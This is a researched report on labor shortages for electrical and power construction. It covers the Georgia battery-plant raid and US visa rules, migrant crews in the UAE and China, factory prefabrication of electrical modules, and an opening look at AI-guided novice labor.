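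Installation stopped because much of the equipment was proprietary, and few people besides the detained technicians knew how to set it up. By mid-November, installation had resumed and about 30 of them were back at work, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Some Korean techs swept up in Hyundai campus ICE raid return* (2025). The State Department had restored the visas of about 180 detained technicians.

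Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, predicted a week after the raid that it would delay the opening by two to three months. In April 2026, with the plant about to open, he said it was "launching on time," according to Semafor's *Hyundai-LG opening battery plant after US ICE raid causes monthslong delays* (2026). The original target was early 2026, so the final delay was probably at most three months. Muñoz had reason to play down the delay, but he also said his crews had hurried to catch up, so they may have made up lost time.

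The two governments then clarified the visa rules without changing the law. At talks on September 30, American officials confirmed that Korean companies could send workers on B-1 visas or ESTA to install, inspect and maintain equipment bought abroad. The American embassy in Seoul opened a help desk for investors in December. Early in 2026 the State Department added "specialized trainers", who teach American workers to use foreign equipment or processes, to the B-1 rules. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs warns that this guidance doesn't bind border officers, so a visitor with the right visa could still face questions on arrival.

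Koreans received an average of 2,027 business and tourist visas a month in January and February 2026, up from 1,212 a month in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US issuance of nonimmigrant visas for Koreans falls by 8%* (2026). Some of the increase may come from technicians who would previously have used ESTA. A year after the raid, Kang found that Korean companies were sending fewer workers and hiring more Americans, but still couldn't find enough people with the right skills.

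The Partner with Korea Act, a bill in Congress, would create a new E-4 work visa for Korean professionals, with up to 15,000 available a year, each lasting up to two years and renewable. Members of Congress have introduced versions of the bill since 2013, but none has passed. By August 2026 the current bill had 15 supporters in the House, including its two original sponsors, and no Senate version, according to NewsTomato's *(테크벨트의 한국인들)④비자 협의 진전에도…현장 지원은 기업 몫* (2026). Even if the bill passed, it would probably help engineers more than electricians because the visa is for professionals.

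### Immigrants already in construction

Immigrants make up roughly a quarter of American construction workers. The share is closer to half in roofing and drywall, but perhaps one in six among electricians. Licensing, apprenticeship requirements and the need to pass an exam in English probably explain much of the difference.

About 137,000 of the country's electricians, or one in six, are immigrants, and most of them are probably citizens or legal residents. If a tenth of the immigrant electricians left, the loss of 13,700 workers would cancel almost two years of the trade's projected growth.

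Immigration enforcement may slow electrical work more by removing workers in other trades than by removing electricians. Unauthorized immigrants can more easily get work pouring concrete than work that requires a license, and electricians can't wire a building until other crews have put up its walls. Enforcement may also lead people to leave without being arrested. Kang cites an immigrant rights group, MESE, which said the Georgia raid contributed to an exodus of skilled workers from the area. It is harder to tell how much recent enforcement has reduced the national supply of construction labor, because a slump in home building can also shrink crews.

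### How the United Arab Emirates staffs its projects

The United Arab Emirates has been able to build a lot by freely admitting foreign construction workers. About nine in ten of its residents are foreigners. Contractors recruit electricians, pipefitters and laborers from countries such as India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines, test their skills and house them in camps. Contractors therefore don't have to wait for local schools to train workers.

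Korean contractors used migrant labor to build the Barakah nuclear plant in Abu Dhabi. Its four reactors have a capacity of 5.6 GW, two and a half times that of Vogtle's two new ones. At its peak the site had roughly 18,000 workers, about twice as many as Vogtle. All four reactors were operating 12 years after construction began, but the first opened about four years late, partly because its operators weren't ready. A project with enough migrant craft workers can still lack other staff it needs. Abu Dhabi is now planning a 5-GW AI data center campus, which will probably depend on migrant crews too.

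The workers bear much of the burden. An electrician from South Asia may earn a few hundred dollars a month, compared with about $5,300 for the median American electrician. Workers need an employer to hold a residence permit, although the government has made it easier to change jobs. Recruiters often charge illegal fees that leave workers in debt before they arrive. The government bans strikes and independent unions, so workers have little power to refuse dangerous work or long days in the heat.

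### Wages, safety and the case for more visas

American unions and their allies see some of the same dangers in the H-2B program. Migration that Works (2026), a coalition that campaigns for migrant workers' rights, told Congress that workers who depend on one employer may have to choose between staying in an abusive job and going home in debt. It argued that low pay and unsafe conditions for migrants lower standards for Americans in the same industries. The danger would be greater in electrical work, because a worker afraid to report an unsafe live circuit puts the whole crew at risk.

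Unions can also point to Americans who want the jobs. According to Fortune (2026), a boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that took no apprentices for four years is now assembling a class of more than 200. Electrical apprenticeships have far more applicants than places, too. If contractors could easily hire trained workers from abroad, they would have less reason to pay for training Americans.

Employers reply that a project can't wait four years for an apprentice to qualify. They also argue that foreign specialists create work for Americans, and the Georgia plant supports that argument. By April 2026 the plant had more than 500 employees, and Hyundai said the "vast majority" of those making batteries were local.

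The employers' argument is strongest for technicians who know a particular machine. It is weaker for ordinary electricians, because companies can less credibly claim a shortage if they haven't first offered higher pay and more apprenticeships. The unions' objection about abuse concerns the terms of the visa more than where the worker comes from. The coalition asks for visas that let workers change employers, a ban on recruitment fees and equal labor protections.

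On those terms, foreign electricians could help train Americans as well as compete with them. Suppose the country admitted 10,000 experienced electricians, states licensed them after a test, and each electrician supervised one additional apprentice. If a new apprentice does 44 percent as much work as a journey-level electrician, the electricians and apprentices together would initially do the work of about 14,400 journey-level electricians, before subtracting time spent teaching. If half the apprentices finished, the country would have 5,000 more American electricians after four years, even if all the foreign ones went home.

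## How does China staff and organize its power construction?

China builds power plants roughly ten times as fast as the United States. According to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026), China added 550 GW of generating capacity in 2025, 80 percent of it wind and solar. It also added 47,529 km (29,500 miles) of transmission line at 220 kV and above, 41 percent more than in 2024.

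The earlier American estimates were 3 hours of labor per kilowatt for solar and wind, 4 for other plants, and 6,000 per mile of line. At those rates, as a rough estimate, the work China did in 2025 would occupy just under a million full-time workers, not counting work on substations and local distribution lines.

### Who does the work

Grid companies have their own construction arms. State Grid, which runs the grid in most of China, has one in most provinces. A document from State Grid Chongqing Electric Power Company about a 500-kV line in Chongqing lists the company's construction branch as the owner's representative, two institutes as designers, State Grid's local construction arm as builder and another firm as supervisor.

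Two state-owned engineering groups, PowerChina and Energy China, build many of China's power plants through subsidiaries that bid for contracts. The developer of a 2-GW solar base at Lingwu, in the northwest, split the project into at least 12 engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contracts, and a PowerChina subsidiary was among the winners, according to SMM's *The Tender for EPC of the 2GW Composite PV Base in Lingwu* (2025).

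These companies usually supply the managers, engineers and specialist technicians, and hire subcontractors for much of the manual work. The subcontractors rely on rural migrants, who are officially registered in a village but work outside farming. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) counted 301 million rural migrants in 2025, of whom 13.8 percent, or about 41.6 million, worked in construction. A million power workers would be only 2.4 percent of those construction workers.

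Builders also hire people who live along the route. Huanqiu reported that about a thousand local people worked on the Sichuan section of a line from the upper Jinsha River to Hubei province when foundation work peaked. One villager said he had learned to mix concrete and lay grounding wire on the job.

### Pay and certificates

Migrant workers in construction earned an average of 5,880 yuan a month in 2025, or about $830, less than a sixth of what the median American electrician earns. They earned 15 percent more than migrants in manufacturing. But the National Bureau of Statistics divides each person's earnings by the months they worked, so someone who worked eight months at the average wage would have made about 47,000 yuan that year.

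Permanent staff get better pay and benefits. Production workers at larger firms earned an average of 80,739 yuan in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics, though this figure is not specific to electricians. State companies usually add pensions and insurance.

An electrician in China needs a government "special operations" certificate. Applicants must be at least 18, have finished junior secondary school, take safety training and pass written and practical exams. The training usually takes weeks, compared with the 8,000 hours of supervised work that Texas requires for a journey-level license. There are separate certificates for low voltage, high voltage, cables, relay protection and electrical testing. Certificates last six years, with a review after three. Electricians on ordinary building sites come under a different ministry, which requires three months of supervised practice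 after they first qualify.

The certificate shows only that someone can work safely on one kind of equipment, not that they know the whole trade. A technician who commissions a converter station has usually spent years at college and on site. China can therefore put new people to work quickly on simple electrical tasks, but, like the United States, it can't train relay specialists in weeks.

### A 1,420-mile line in 22 months

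The Hami–Chongqing line brings power from Xinjiang, in the far northwest, to the city of Chongqing. It cost 28.6 billion yuan ($4.02 billion), according to *UHV line addresses imbalance in energy map* (Zheng, 2025). The line carries direct current at ultra-high voltage (±800 kV), so it loses little energy over long distances. A converter station in Xinjiang changes alternating current to direct, and another in Chongqing changes it back.

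Construction began on August 8, 2023 (Wang 2023), and the line started delivering power 22 months later, on June 10, 2025. Reaching full capacity probably took closer to 28 months, because China Central Television had reported a plan to start half of the converter equipment in June and the other half in December. Zheng describes the line as fully operational since June, but the tests under way two weeks before the opening covered only the first half of the equipment.

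Chongqing Daily (2025) visited several of the sites. A Shanghai construction company built a section in Gansu that crosses more than 110 km of uninhabited land. Its workers arrived in December 2023 and finished on January 7, 2025. The next day, another crew strung the last wire of the 62.7-km Chongqing section, more than a thousand kilometers away. At the Shanghai company's pace, one crew would have needed more than 20 years to build the whole line.

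In the Gansu desert, loose sand can collapse into a foundation hole. To keep the sand out, crews pressed 1.5-meter-wide steel casings 15 meters into the ground, poured concrete inside and pulled the casings out. Builders of a 200-MW solar plant in the same province used a smaller version of this method for their piles, according to a Chinese engineering paper on that project.

The converter station in Chongqing had more than 2,000 people on site at its peak. Crews worked around the clock in two shifts, moved nearly 3 million cubic meters of earth, and leveled the main areas in four months. The project manager told Chongqing Daily that each day saved on leveling brought the whole project forward by a day.

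At the Xinjiang end, wind and snow limit construction to about seven months a year, so the builders used prefabricated parts for the station's walls and 8 km of cable trenches. Technicians then had to run more than 200 tests on the first half of the equipment. One said that at the most critical stage they worked 20 days in a row, often until two or three in the morning.

Crews had finished stringing at least two sections in January, five months before the line opened. If the other sections were finished at about the same time, the opening date depended on the converter stations, and more lineworkers would not have opened the line sooner.

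### A solar base of 1,280 similar blocks

Work on the 4-GW Ruoqiang solar base, also in Xinjiang, started on August 29, 2023 (SMM 2023), three weeks after work began on the Hami–Chongqing line. The owner connected the base to the grid about 16 months later, around December 2024, and expected to finish testing by May or June 2025. Huanqiu reported that 28 people run the base, which has 5.5 million panels on 76 square kilometers of desert.

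The panels are grouped into 1,280 arrays, which average about 4,300 panels and 3.1 MW each and feed four substations. A crew can learn to build one array and then repeat the work for months, much as wartime shipyard welders repeated the same seam.

The project manager told Seetao, a Chinese trade site, that at one point crews had put up racks for 3 GW of panels and finished the civil works for all four substations, but had installed only 700,000 panels, about an eighth of the total. The manufacturer Huasun (2024) says it then produced and delivered 1.8 GW of panels in the three months from May 2024. Panel deliveries may therefore have delayed the work more than a shortage of crews did.

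Smaller projects can go faster. Builders in Tibet finished a 420-MW solar farm with batteries, at an altitude of 4,400 meters, in just over seven months, according to the Fujian Provincial Government (2026).

### Repetition and parallel work

Chinese builders routinely divide a long line among many contractors. A 2,383 km line from Gansu to Hunan had 18 construction sections, according to Zhou. One 51 km section had 110 towers, mostly on mountain ridges.

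Dividing the work among many sites helps most where each site is slow. *China builds world's highest UHVDC transmission project* (Ding, 2025) reported that one section of the Jinsha River line needed nearly 75,000 tons of material for 113 mountain towers. The contractor built 36 km of road and 82 cableways, each able to carry less than 5 tons of tower parts a day. Moving all the material by cableway would have taken at least six months with all 82 running, and about 40 years with only one.

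Before full-scale work, contractors often put up a trial tower to check their method. On a line from Gansu to Zhejiang, crews put up trial towers at two distant sites at the same time, according to CRI's *Gansu–Zhejiang ±800 kV UHVDC Transmission Project (Gansu Section) Completes Pilot Tower Erection* (2025).

Standard designs move some of the problem-solving off site. State Grid tests the control and protection systems of all its direct-current lines on simulators at one center. Sun and Li (2025) reported that the center was due to test ten lines in 2025 and was running at full capacity. The first line with a fully standardized design, from Shaanxi to Anhui, passed these tests that year. The Anhui section went into service nearly three months early, according to Power Line's *SGCC commissions Anhui section of ±800 kV UHVDC line ahead of schedule* (2025). This may reflect the benefits of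 standardization, though the original schedule may have been generous. The single test center could become a bottleneck if China wanted to build twice as many lines.

A steady flow of projects lets companies keep experienced people. China had 42 ultra-high-voltage lines in operation at the end of 2024, according to Ding, and 45 by late 2025, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *China Puts 45 Ultra-high-voltage Projects into Operation* (2025). Before work on the Hami line began, Chongqing had gained experience from two earlier lines that cross its territory. Vogtle's builders had no such background. However, in China the permanent staff probably carry most of the experience from one project to the next, because migrant crews may leave when a subcontract ends.

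The flow should continue, though perhaps more slowly. The government's five-year plan for the power system aims for a grid that can absorb at least 2,800 GW of new energy, mostly wind and solar, by 2030. China had about 2,040 GW of wind and solar in October 2026, so reaching the target would require adding about 180 GW a year, compared with the 440 GW it added in 2025.

Migrant workers also make it easier to staff remote sites. In 2025, 67.7 million of them worked outside their home province. The special operations certificate is valid nationwide, so a Shanghai company can send its electricians to Gansu without having them recertified.

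Workers still have to assemble some equipment on site. The main transformers for a substation at 3,450 meters in Sichuan weighed nearly 400 tons each, so the manufacturer shipped them in more than ten pieces, and workers put them together in a special building there, Chongqing Daily (2024) reported.

### Labor per kilowatt and per mile

Chinese projects probably use more labor than American ones, but the evidence is thin. SolarPACES's *SIDC Ruoqiang 100MW Tower + 900MW PV CSP Project* gives 2,000 job-years for a plant that combines 900 MW of solar panels with a 100-MW tower heated by mirrors. If a job-year is 2,000 to 3,000 hours, that is 4 to 6 hours per kilowatt, versus the 3 hours assumed for an American solar farm. The estimate would be ten times higher if the job-years covered only the tower. At 4 to 6 hours per kilowatt, the 4-GW Ruoqiang base would have needed an average of 4,000 to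 6,000 workers, each working 250 hours a month.

Seetao reported that more than 160 workers were building a 25.8-km, 220-kV line in Hubei during a holiday push. If 160 people each worked 250 hours a month for six months, the line took about 15,000 hours of labor per mile, two and a half times the American assumption. But much of the route is mountainous, which may explain some of the difference, and both figures depend on guesses about how long the crew was there.

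These figures also allow a rough estimate of the workforce for the Hami–Chongqing line. If each converter station averaged 1,000 workers for 22 months, the two stations would have taken 11 million worker-hours. At 6,000 to 15,000 worker-hours per mile, the line itself would have taken another 9 to 21 million. The whole project would then have employed an average of 3,500 to 6,000 workers. The true number could be higher, because ±800 kV towers are much heavier than 220 kV towers.

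Chinese builders can afford extra labor because it is cheap. If a migrant worker costs an employer $5 an hour, including overhead, six hours of work adds $30 to the cost of a kilowatt of solar. In the United States, three hours at $100 would add $300, more than half of the Ruoqiang base's total cost per kilowatt. A Chinese contractor who is behind schedule can therefore double the crew for far less than it would cost in the United States.

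### Is labor the reason China builds fast?

Labor helps to explain how much China can build at once. It is a weaker explanation for how quickly China finishes any one project.

China had plenty of construction workers throughout the 15 years that the Hami–Chongqing line took to go from the first agreement to the first power. Xinjiang and Chongqing signed the agreement in 2010, but in 2012 the authorities ruled that the project wasn't ready, partly because Chongqing couldn't yet use that much electricity. Planning resumed in 2017. Guo and Cui (2024) reported that a 1,000-kV line between Sichuan and Chongqing also took 15 years from early planning to operation.

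Construction of the Hami line began 19 days after the national planning agency approved it on July 20, 2023. Land and permits cause fewer delays in China because the state or village collectives own all the land, and residents have few ways to stop a national project in court. In the United States, developers first proposed SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006. Construction didn't begin until 2023, a 17-year wait that more lineworkers would not have shortened.

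Financing is also easier to get, because State Grid can borrow cheaply from state banks and doesn't have to persuade private investors to back each line. Grid companies invested 639.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion) in 2025. Chinese factories also make nearly all the equipment, so developers are less exposed to the long waits for transformers and breakers that American developers describe.

Even in China, less important projects can be slow. The 500-kV line within Chongqing municipality took more than 29 months, from September 2022 to February 2025. That is seven months longer than the Hami line took to start delivering power, although both drew on the same regional workforce. High-priority projects probably get crews, equipment and officials' attention first.

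The slowdown in solar construction in 2026 is also hard to explain by labor. China installed about 124 GW of solar in the first ten months, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), far less than in the same months of 2025. Developers had become more cautious after the government stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar and wind projects in June 2025, and nothing suggests a shortage of installers. Total generating capacity still grew by 10.9 percent, or roughly 410 GW, in the year to October, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026).

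The best argument for labor's importance is that, even with these advantages, China needs about a million people to build 550 GW in a year. The property slump made them easier to hire. Caixin's *As China’s Rural Migrants Leave Construction, Those Who Stay Are Earning More* (2025) reported that 19 percent of migrants worked in construction in 2021, when the slump began. By 2025 the share was 13.8 percent, which means the industry had lost about 14 million migrant workers. Power projects could hire from that group without outbidding other employers, while the United States has no similar reserve of workers.

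### Older workers

China's migrant workers are getting older. Their average age was 43.3 in 2025, the highest since records began in 2008, according to Caixin's *China's Rural Migrant Workers Age as Shift to Services Weighs on Pay* (2026). Between 2021 and 2025, the share over 50 rose from 27.3 to 32 percent, while the share aged 30 or under fell from 21 to 17 percent. These figures cover all industries, and construction workers are probably older than average, since many young migrants prefer factory or delivery work.

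Some cities bar men over 60 from construction sites, so many of these workers will have to leave within ten years. Migrants have also become a little less willing to travel far for work. The number working outside their home province fell by 1.1 percent in 2025, while the number who moved within their province rose by 1.9 percent.

Pay shows no sign of a shortage so far. Migrant workers' pay in construction rose 2.4 percent in 2025, almost the same as the 2.3 percent for all migrant workers. About 51 million migrant workers, 17 percent of the 301 million total, are still aged 30 or under. Power companies could probably attract the few they need by paying more, though people willing to climb towers in the desert may be harder to find than the averages suggest.

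### Accidents and official figures

China's official figures probably understate workplace deaths, since subcontractors have reason to hide them and small firms may never report them. The National Bureau of Statistics reported 18,261 deaths in work accidents in 2025, down 7 percent, and a rate of 1.04 per 100,000 workers in industry, mining and commerce. The American rate for all workers was about 3.5 in 2023, partly because it includes people who die in road accidents while working. Even so, it is hard to believe that Chinese workplaces are three times as safe.

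No separate rate is published for power construction, but one disaster shows the danger of rushing. In 2016, a scaffold collapsed inside an unfinished cooling tower at the Fengcheng power plant in Jiangxi province, killing 73 people. Managers had shortened the project's schedule, and investigators found that workers had removed the molds before the concrete was strong enough. The night shifts and 20-day stretches of work on the Hami line carried a similar danger, although the line opened without any widely reported disaster.

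Much of the information about Chinese crews comes from state media, which rarely report delays or unpaid wages. Sources disagree even on basic figures. Zheng gives the Hami line's length as 2,260 km rather than 2,290. Seetao puts the cost of the Ruoqiang base at about 11 billion yuan, while PVTime's *4GW! China Operates Largest PV Plant in Desert* puts it at 15.6 billion. The official migrant survey, which samples 86,000 rural households, is more systematic, but it doesn't separate electricians from bricklayers or power plants from apartment blocks.

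## How much field work can be moved into factories?

Builders can move some of an electrician's work off site through prefabrication, in which a factory assembles and tests equipment before delivery. It suits data centers best, because they repeat the same rooms many times and need far more electrician hours than the plants that power them. Prefabrication doesn't always reduce total labor, but it lets people who aren't electricians do more of the work.

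### What factories can build

The simplest assembly is a rack, a steel frame that holds conduit and cable tray, and often pipes and air ducts. Crews hang it from the ceiling and connect it to the next rack. Typical racks at a hospital in Denver were 25 feet long and 8 feet wide, according to *Prefabrication Benefits & Drivers for Successful Implementation* (2014), a report by the hospital's builder, Mortenson.

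A power skid is an open frame holding electrical equipment, such as a transformer, switchgear and backup batteries, that is already wired together. With walls and a roof, it becomes a module. Siemens' *Custom power distribution modules* describes a skid, designed with the data center company Compass, that joins a transformer to medium-voltage switchgear.

An e-house is an enclosure holding switchgear and controls that is built and tested in a factory, then shipped to the site as one unit. A modular substation consists of several such units that crews connect on site. A mobile substation has its transformer and switchgear on trailers, and utilities mainly use it to keep customers supplied while crews replace a failed transformer or upgrade a substation.

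Large transmission substations are harder to prefabricate. Bare conductors at 345 kV need several feet of air between them, so the equipment spreads across a yard, and the main transformers are too heavy to ship with other equipment. Even less of the work on power lines can move into factories, because crews still have to set the poles and string the wire along the whole route.

### Building an e-house

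*Design and application of e-houses in petrochemical plants* (Wang, 2026) describes three e-houses at a plant in India. The largest was 84 feet long and weighed 86 tons. The table compares using an e-house with building a similar substation on site.

| Step | Built on site | E-house |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Crews pour foundations for a building | Crews pour simple concrete piers while the factory works |
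| Enclosure | Crews put up the building | Factory workers weld a steel enclosure |
| Equipment | Crews install each cabinet after it arrives | Factory workers install all the cabinets |
| Internal wiring | Electricians run and terminate the cables | Factory workers do this before shipping |
| First tests | Technicians test the equipment on site | The factory tests the whole unit while the owner watches |
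| Placement | None needed | A crane lifts the unit onto its piers |
| Outside connections | Electricians connect incoming and outgoing cables | Electricians do the same |
| Final tests | Technicians test the complete system | Technicians check the connections and the complete system |

The three e-houses took 45 days in the factory and 15 days on site, according to an article in the Q3 2026 issue of *PTQ*, a refining trade magazine. The project team calculated that this saved at least 90 days compared with a conventional substation. But nobody built the conventional substation, so the saving depends on the team's estimate of how long it would have taken. The 45 days also exclude the time to design the e-houses and buy their switchgear.

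Wang, an engineer at the contractor CTCI, estimates that about 80 percent of installation and testing moves to the factory. Manufacturers make similar claims. Siemens advertises that its e-houses cut on-site work by up to 80 percent and lead times by up to 50 percent, though these are best-case figures.

### Does factory work take fewer hours?

Suppose a project takes 100,000 field hours, and the builder moves 40 percent of them to a factory that needs 0.6 hours for each field hour it replaces:

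field hours = 100,000 − 40,000 = 60,000

factory hours = 40,000 × 0.6 = 24,000

total hours = 60,000 + 24,000 = 84,000

Total labor falls by only 16 percent, but the same field workforce could build 67 percent more projects, which matters more for a country short of electricians.

Moving 40 percent would be a large change for most contractors. Caulfield (2024) reported that more than 250 contractors spent an average of 18 percent of their craft labor hours on prefabrication (*Contractors expect to spend more time on prefabrication, according to FMI study*).

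The 0.6 figure can be tested against the Denver hospital, where Mortenson and University of Colorado researchers compared prefabricating four kinds of parts with building them on site.

| Part | Labor hours moved off site | Change in total labor hours | Workdays saved | Change in direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 78,000 | −27,700 | 52 | +4.6% |
| Exterior wall panels | 33,000 | −5,000 | 41 | −3.7% |
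| Racks of pipe, duct and conduit | 24,000 | +4,700 | 20 | +21.7% |
| Wall units behind patients' beds | 16,000 | −1,300 | 0 | +7.6% |
| All four | 150,500 | −29,500 | 72 | +6.0% |

Overall, the off-site work took about 0.8 hours for each field hour it replaced, mostly thanks to the bathrooms. The racks, which most resemble data center work, took about 1.2 hours. At that ratio, total labor in the example would rise to 108,000 hours, although field labor would still fall to 60,000. A factory that made thousands of identical racks would probably need fewer hours per rack than a warehouse that made 166.

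The $4.3 million in CU Boulder's *Using prefabrication in construction of new Denver hospital saved $4.3M* (2014) refers to savings in indirect costs; direct costs rose. Antillón, Morris and Gregor (2014) concluded in *A Value-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis of Prefabrication Processes in the Healthcare Sector* that the main benefits were a shorter schedule and less labor on site. Gregor worked for Mortenson, a builder that promoted prefabrication, so the study wasn't fully independent, but the company had little reason to invent a 21.7 percent cost increase.

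In interviews for *Benefits and Barriers of Off Site Construction in Hospital Projects* (2021), a University of Washington report, nearly all the respondents said that off-site construction was no cheaper in itself and that any savings came from finishing sooner.

Other reported savings don't show whether total labor fell, because they leave out the factory's hours. Interstates (2023), an electrical contractor, claims to have installed 4,200 feet of overhead conduit in three hours on site instead of about ten days. At a Department of Energy laboratory, project leaders estimated that nearly 70 percent of the labor on 66 racks took place off site, according to Construction Owners' *DOE Lab Project Highlights Growing Role of Prefabrication in High-Tech Construction* (2026).

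### What still has to happen on site

Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, modeled a 50-MW AI data center for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimate that moving mechanical and electrical work into factories would cut the field hours for that work from 12,000 per megawatt to 4,500, or by 63 percent. Licensed electricians' hours would fall by about 85 percent, but construction time by only about 36 percent.

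Prefabrication shortens a project's schedule less than it reduces field labor, because the first and last stages hardly change. By one estimate, a typical hall takes 22 months: about 5 for groundworks, 3.5 for the building's shell, 9 for mechanical and electrical work, and 4.5 for commissioning. If prefabrication cut the shell to 2 months and the mechanical and electrical work to 3, the project would still take 14.5 months, including 9.5 months of groundworks and commissioning that better modules could do little to shorten.

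Factory tests can prove that each module works by itself, but the utility supply, generators and batteries are first connected to each other on site. Control-system checks also take a long time, because a large site may have hundreds of power distribution units, each with dozens or hundreds of links to test. Some owners now do some of these checks in the factory and repeat some tests after delivery. Bontigui and colleagues warn that some projects meet six-to-nine-month schedules partly by cutting commissioning short, so problems appear once the data center is running.

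The remaining field work also needs more skill on average. Suppose 10,000 of the example's 100,000 field hours go to medium-voltage cable terminations and final tests, none of which can move to a factory. Their share of the field work rises from 10 percent to 17 percent. If builders use the saved hours to build 67 percent more projects, they need 67 percent more people who can do those terminations and tests. Prefabrication would therefore relieve the shortage of electricians sooner than any shortage of commissioning specialists.

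### Why factories can hire faster

A factory can divide the work into narrow tasks, much as wartime shipyards did with welding. One person installs the same type of breaker in the same type of cabinet every day, and an inspector checks each cabinet before it moves on. New workers can learn one of these tasks without learning to read a whole building's drawings.

Factory workers usually don't need an electrician's license, because state licenses generally cover installation in buildings rather than equipment manufacturing. Factories rely instead on supervisors, inspections and product certification.

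A company can also put its factory where workers already live. EC&M notes that people are easier to recruit when they can work in a climate-controlled building and go home every night. Helix Electric, the contractor with a traveling crew, opened a 120,000-square-foot factory near Phoenix a few years ago and has already outgrown it. A second shift could nearly double a factory's output without a larger building, if enough parts were available.

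The gap in labor costs between field and factory comes more from overtime and site premiums than from base wages. EC&M's *Measuring the Cost Benefits of Prefabrication* (2023) lists cheaper, less skilled labor among the advantages of factory work, but Bontigui and colleagues cite government averages of $34 an hour for construction and $33 for factories. Overtime and site premiums raise the effective cost of a field electrician to about $63 an hour.

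By these estimates, a data center boom could need far fewer electricians. If electricians do two thirds of the 12,000 field hours per megawatt, adding 50 GW of data centers a year would take 200,000 of them, slightly below the earlier range of 225,000 to 350,000. Cutting field hours by 85 percent would reduce that to 30,000, and a cut half as large would reduce it to 115,000.

Moving 7,500 field hours per megawatt into factories would create 4,500 to 9,000 factory hours per megawatt, if each field hour takes 0.6 to 1.2 factory hours to replace. At 50 GW a year, the factories would need 112,500 to 225,000 workers, less than 2 percent of the more than 12 million people employed in American manufacturing. Finding these workers should be much easier than finding 170,000 more electricians. But the 85 percent cut comes from a model, and no project described here has measured a saving that large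 across a whole data center.

### Data centers in 2025 and 2026

Amazon has one of the most ambitious plans. Business Insider reported in April 2026 that the company wanted to build much of its data halls in factories, in an effort called Project Houdini. According to Channel IAM, fitting out a hall on site takes 60,000 to 80,000 labor hours and about 15 weeks before workers can install any servers. Amazon hopes to cut those 15 weeks to two or three and save up to 50,000 on-site electrician hours per project.

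Shih (2026) noted in *Amazon's Project Houdini reported to be underway* that Amazon hadn't officially confirmed the project at that point. By July, Bontigui and colleagues reported that factories in Houston, Salt Lake City and Topeka were building the skids, with early deliveries to Texas and South Bend, Indiana. The savings are still targets rather than results.

Compass has used prefabrication for longer. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that factories make 70 to 85 percent of each building, and that crews put up the frame and roof in 18 to 21 days. Compass has a five-year agreement with Siemens for up to 1,500 of the medium-voltage skids. Another data center company, QTS, repeats a standard power unit and keeps about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas for equipment with long delivery times.

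Meta has instead sped up construction of the building shell. In New Albany, Ohio, it put up eight fabric-covered halls within about nine months of announcing them in July 2025, while its first five permanent buildings there took two to three years. This comparison overstates the time saved, because a finished fabric hall still needs power, cooling and commissioning.

Chuck Goodrich, the chief executive of Gaylor Electric, told EC&M that many electrical contractors now manufacture more than they install. Gaylor makes only what it will install itself, because Goodrich expects that installation will someday matter more than the product.

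Utilities seem to have published much less about their savings. A utility could use the same e-house design at ten new distribution substations, but it would gain less when extending an old substation, because new equipment has to fit the existing layout.

### Obstacles to prefabrication

Engineers have to settle the design before the factory starts. They must know how much power the building will use and how large the fault currents could be, and these depend on the whole system rather than one skid. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that customizing a standard design can add about eight weeks. An owner who fixes an AI data center's design early may get a building suited to older chips, because the computers change so quickly. Goodrich said in EC&M's *Opportunities and Obstacles in the AI Data Center Market* that designs that once allowed 10 kW per rack of computers now exceed 50 kW.

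Road transport limits the size of each unit. A truck needs no special permit if it is at most 102 inches wide and weighs at most 80,000 pounds loaded, which leaves about 24 tons for the module. One of Schneider Electric's 500-kW power modules weighs 25 tons, and a 1-GW campus would need 2,000 of them. Larger loads may require engineers to check bridges along the route, which takes one to three weeks per state. The limits vary by state. Wang's largest e-house is nearly 18 feet wide, which is well over Ohio's 14-foot threshold for this review but just under Virginia's 18-foot width limit.

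Local inspectors normally look at wiring before crews cover it, but much of a module's wiring is already enclosed when it arrives. The inspector can accept a certificate from the factory or ask to open the panels. UL Solutions, a testing company, certifies modular data centers under a standard called UL 2755 and says this can speed up approval on site. The company sells the certification, but its reasoning is sound, at least where the local inspector accepts the certification.

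Some union contracts restrict prefabrication to protect members' jobs. In 1967 the Supreme Court let union carpenters in Philadelphia refuse to hang doors that a factory had cut to fit. *Modeling and Likelihood Prediction of Prefabrication Feasibility for Electrical Construction Firms*, a study of American contractors, found that union resistance was one of four industry conditions that significantly affected whether prefabrication was feasible. A contractor can avoid such disputes by staffing its factory with union electricians, but the factory then draws on the same scarce workers.

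Factory work can also be defective, as Vogtle's early modules showed. Manufacturers say that more than 95 percent of factory work passes its first inspection, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the field. But some data center operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modules had been unreliable. If field crews have to repair them, the owner can lose all the time saved by using modules. Design mistakes are also more expensive when modules are repeated, because every copy has the same error.

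Finally, factories have shortages too. The manufacturer Vertiv takes more than 12 months to deliver its modular systems, and large suppliers favor big orders, so smaller developers may have to look elsewhere. Factories also have to wait for the same transformers and switchgear as crews on site, so a new factory could train all its workers and still lack the equipment to install in its skids.

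## Can AI guidance let novices do skilled electrical work?

AI guidance already helps beginners with short assembly and wiring tasks, and better systems could let beginners do much of an electrician's routine work. Guidance is less likely to replace an electrician's training altogether. The riskiest tasks depend on touch, judgment about danger or a license, and researchers have mostly tested guidance on easier tasks.

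### The tenfold estimate

In AI-directed labor, people do physical work by following real-time instructions from an AI system. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to come before capable robots because it needs only better AI, while manufacturing millions of robots would take years. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI systems would advise each worker, improve how whole firms operate, and adjust the plans of large projects as work progressed. Robots would take over later, and their numbers might at first double every year or every few years.

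Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote the paper for the research group Forethought, estimate that AI-directed labor could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

better workers × better-run firms × more manual workers = 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10

They call their work "a rough research note" and say they are uncertain how large these gains would be.

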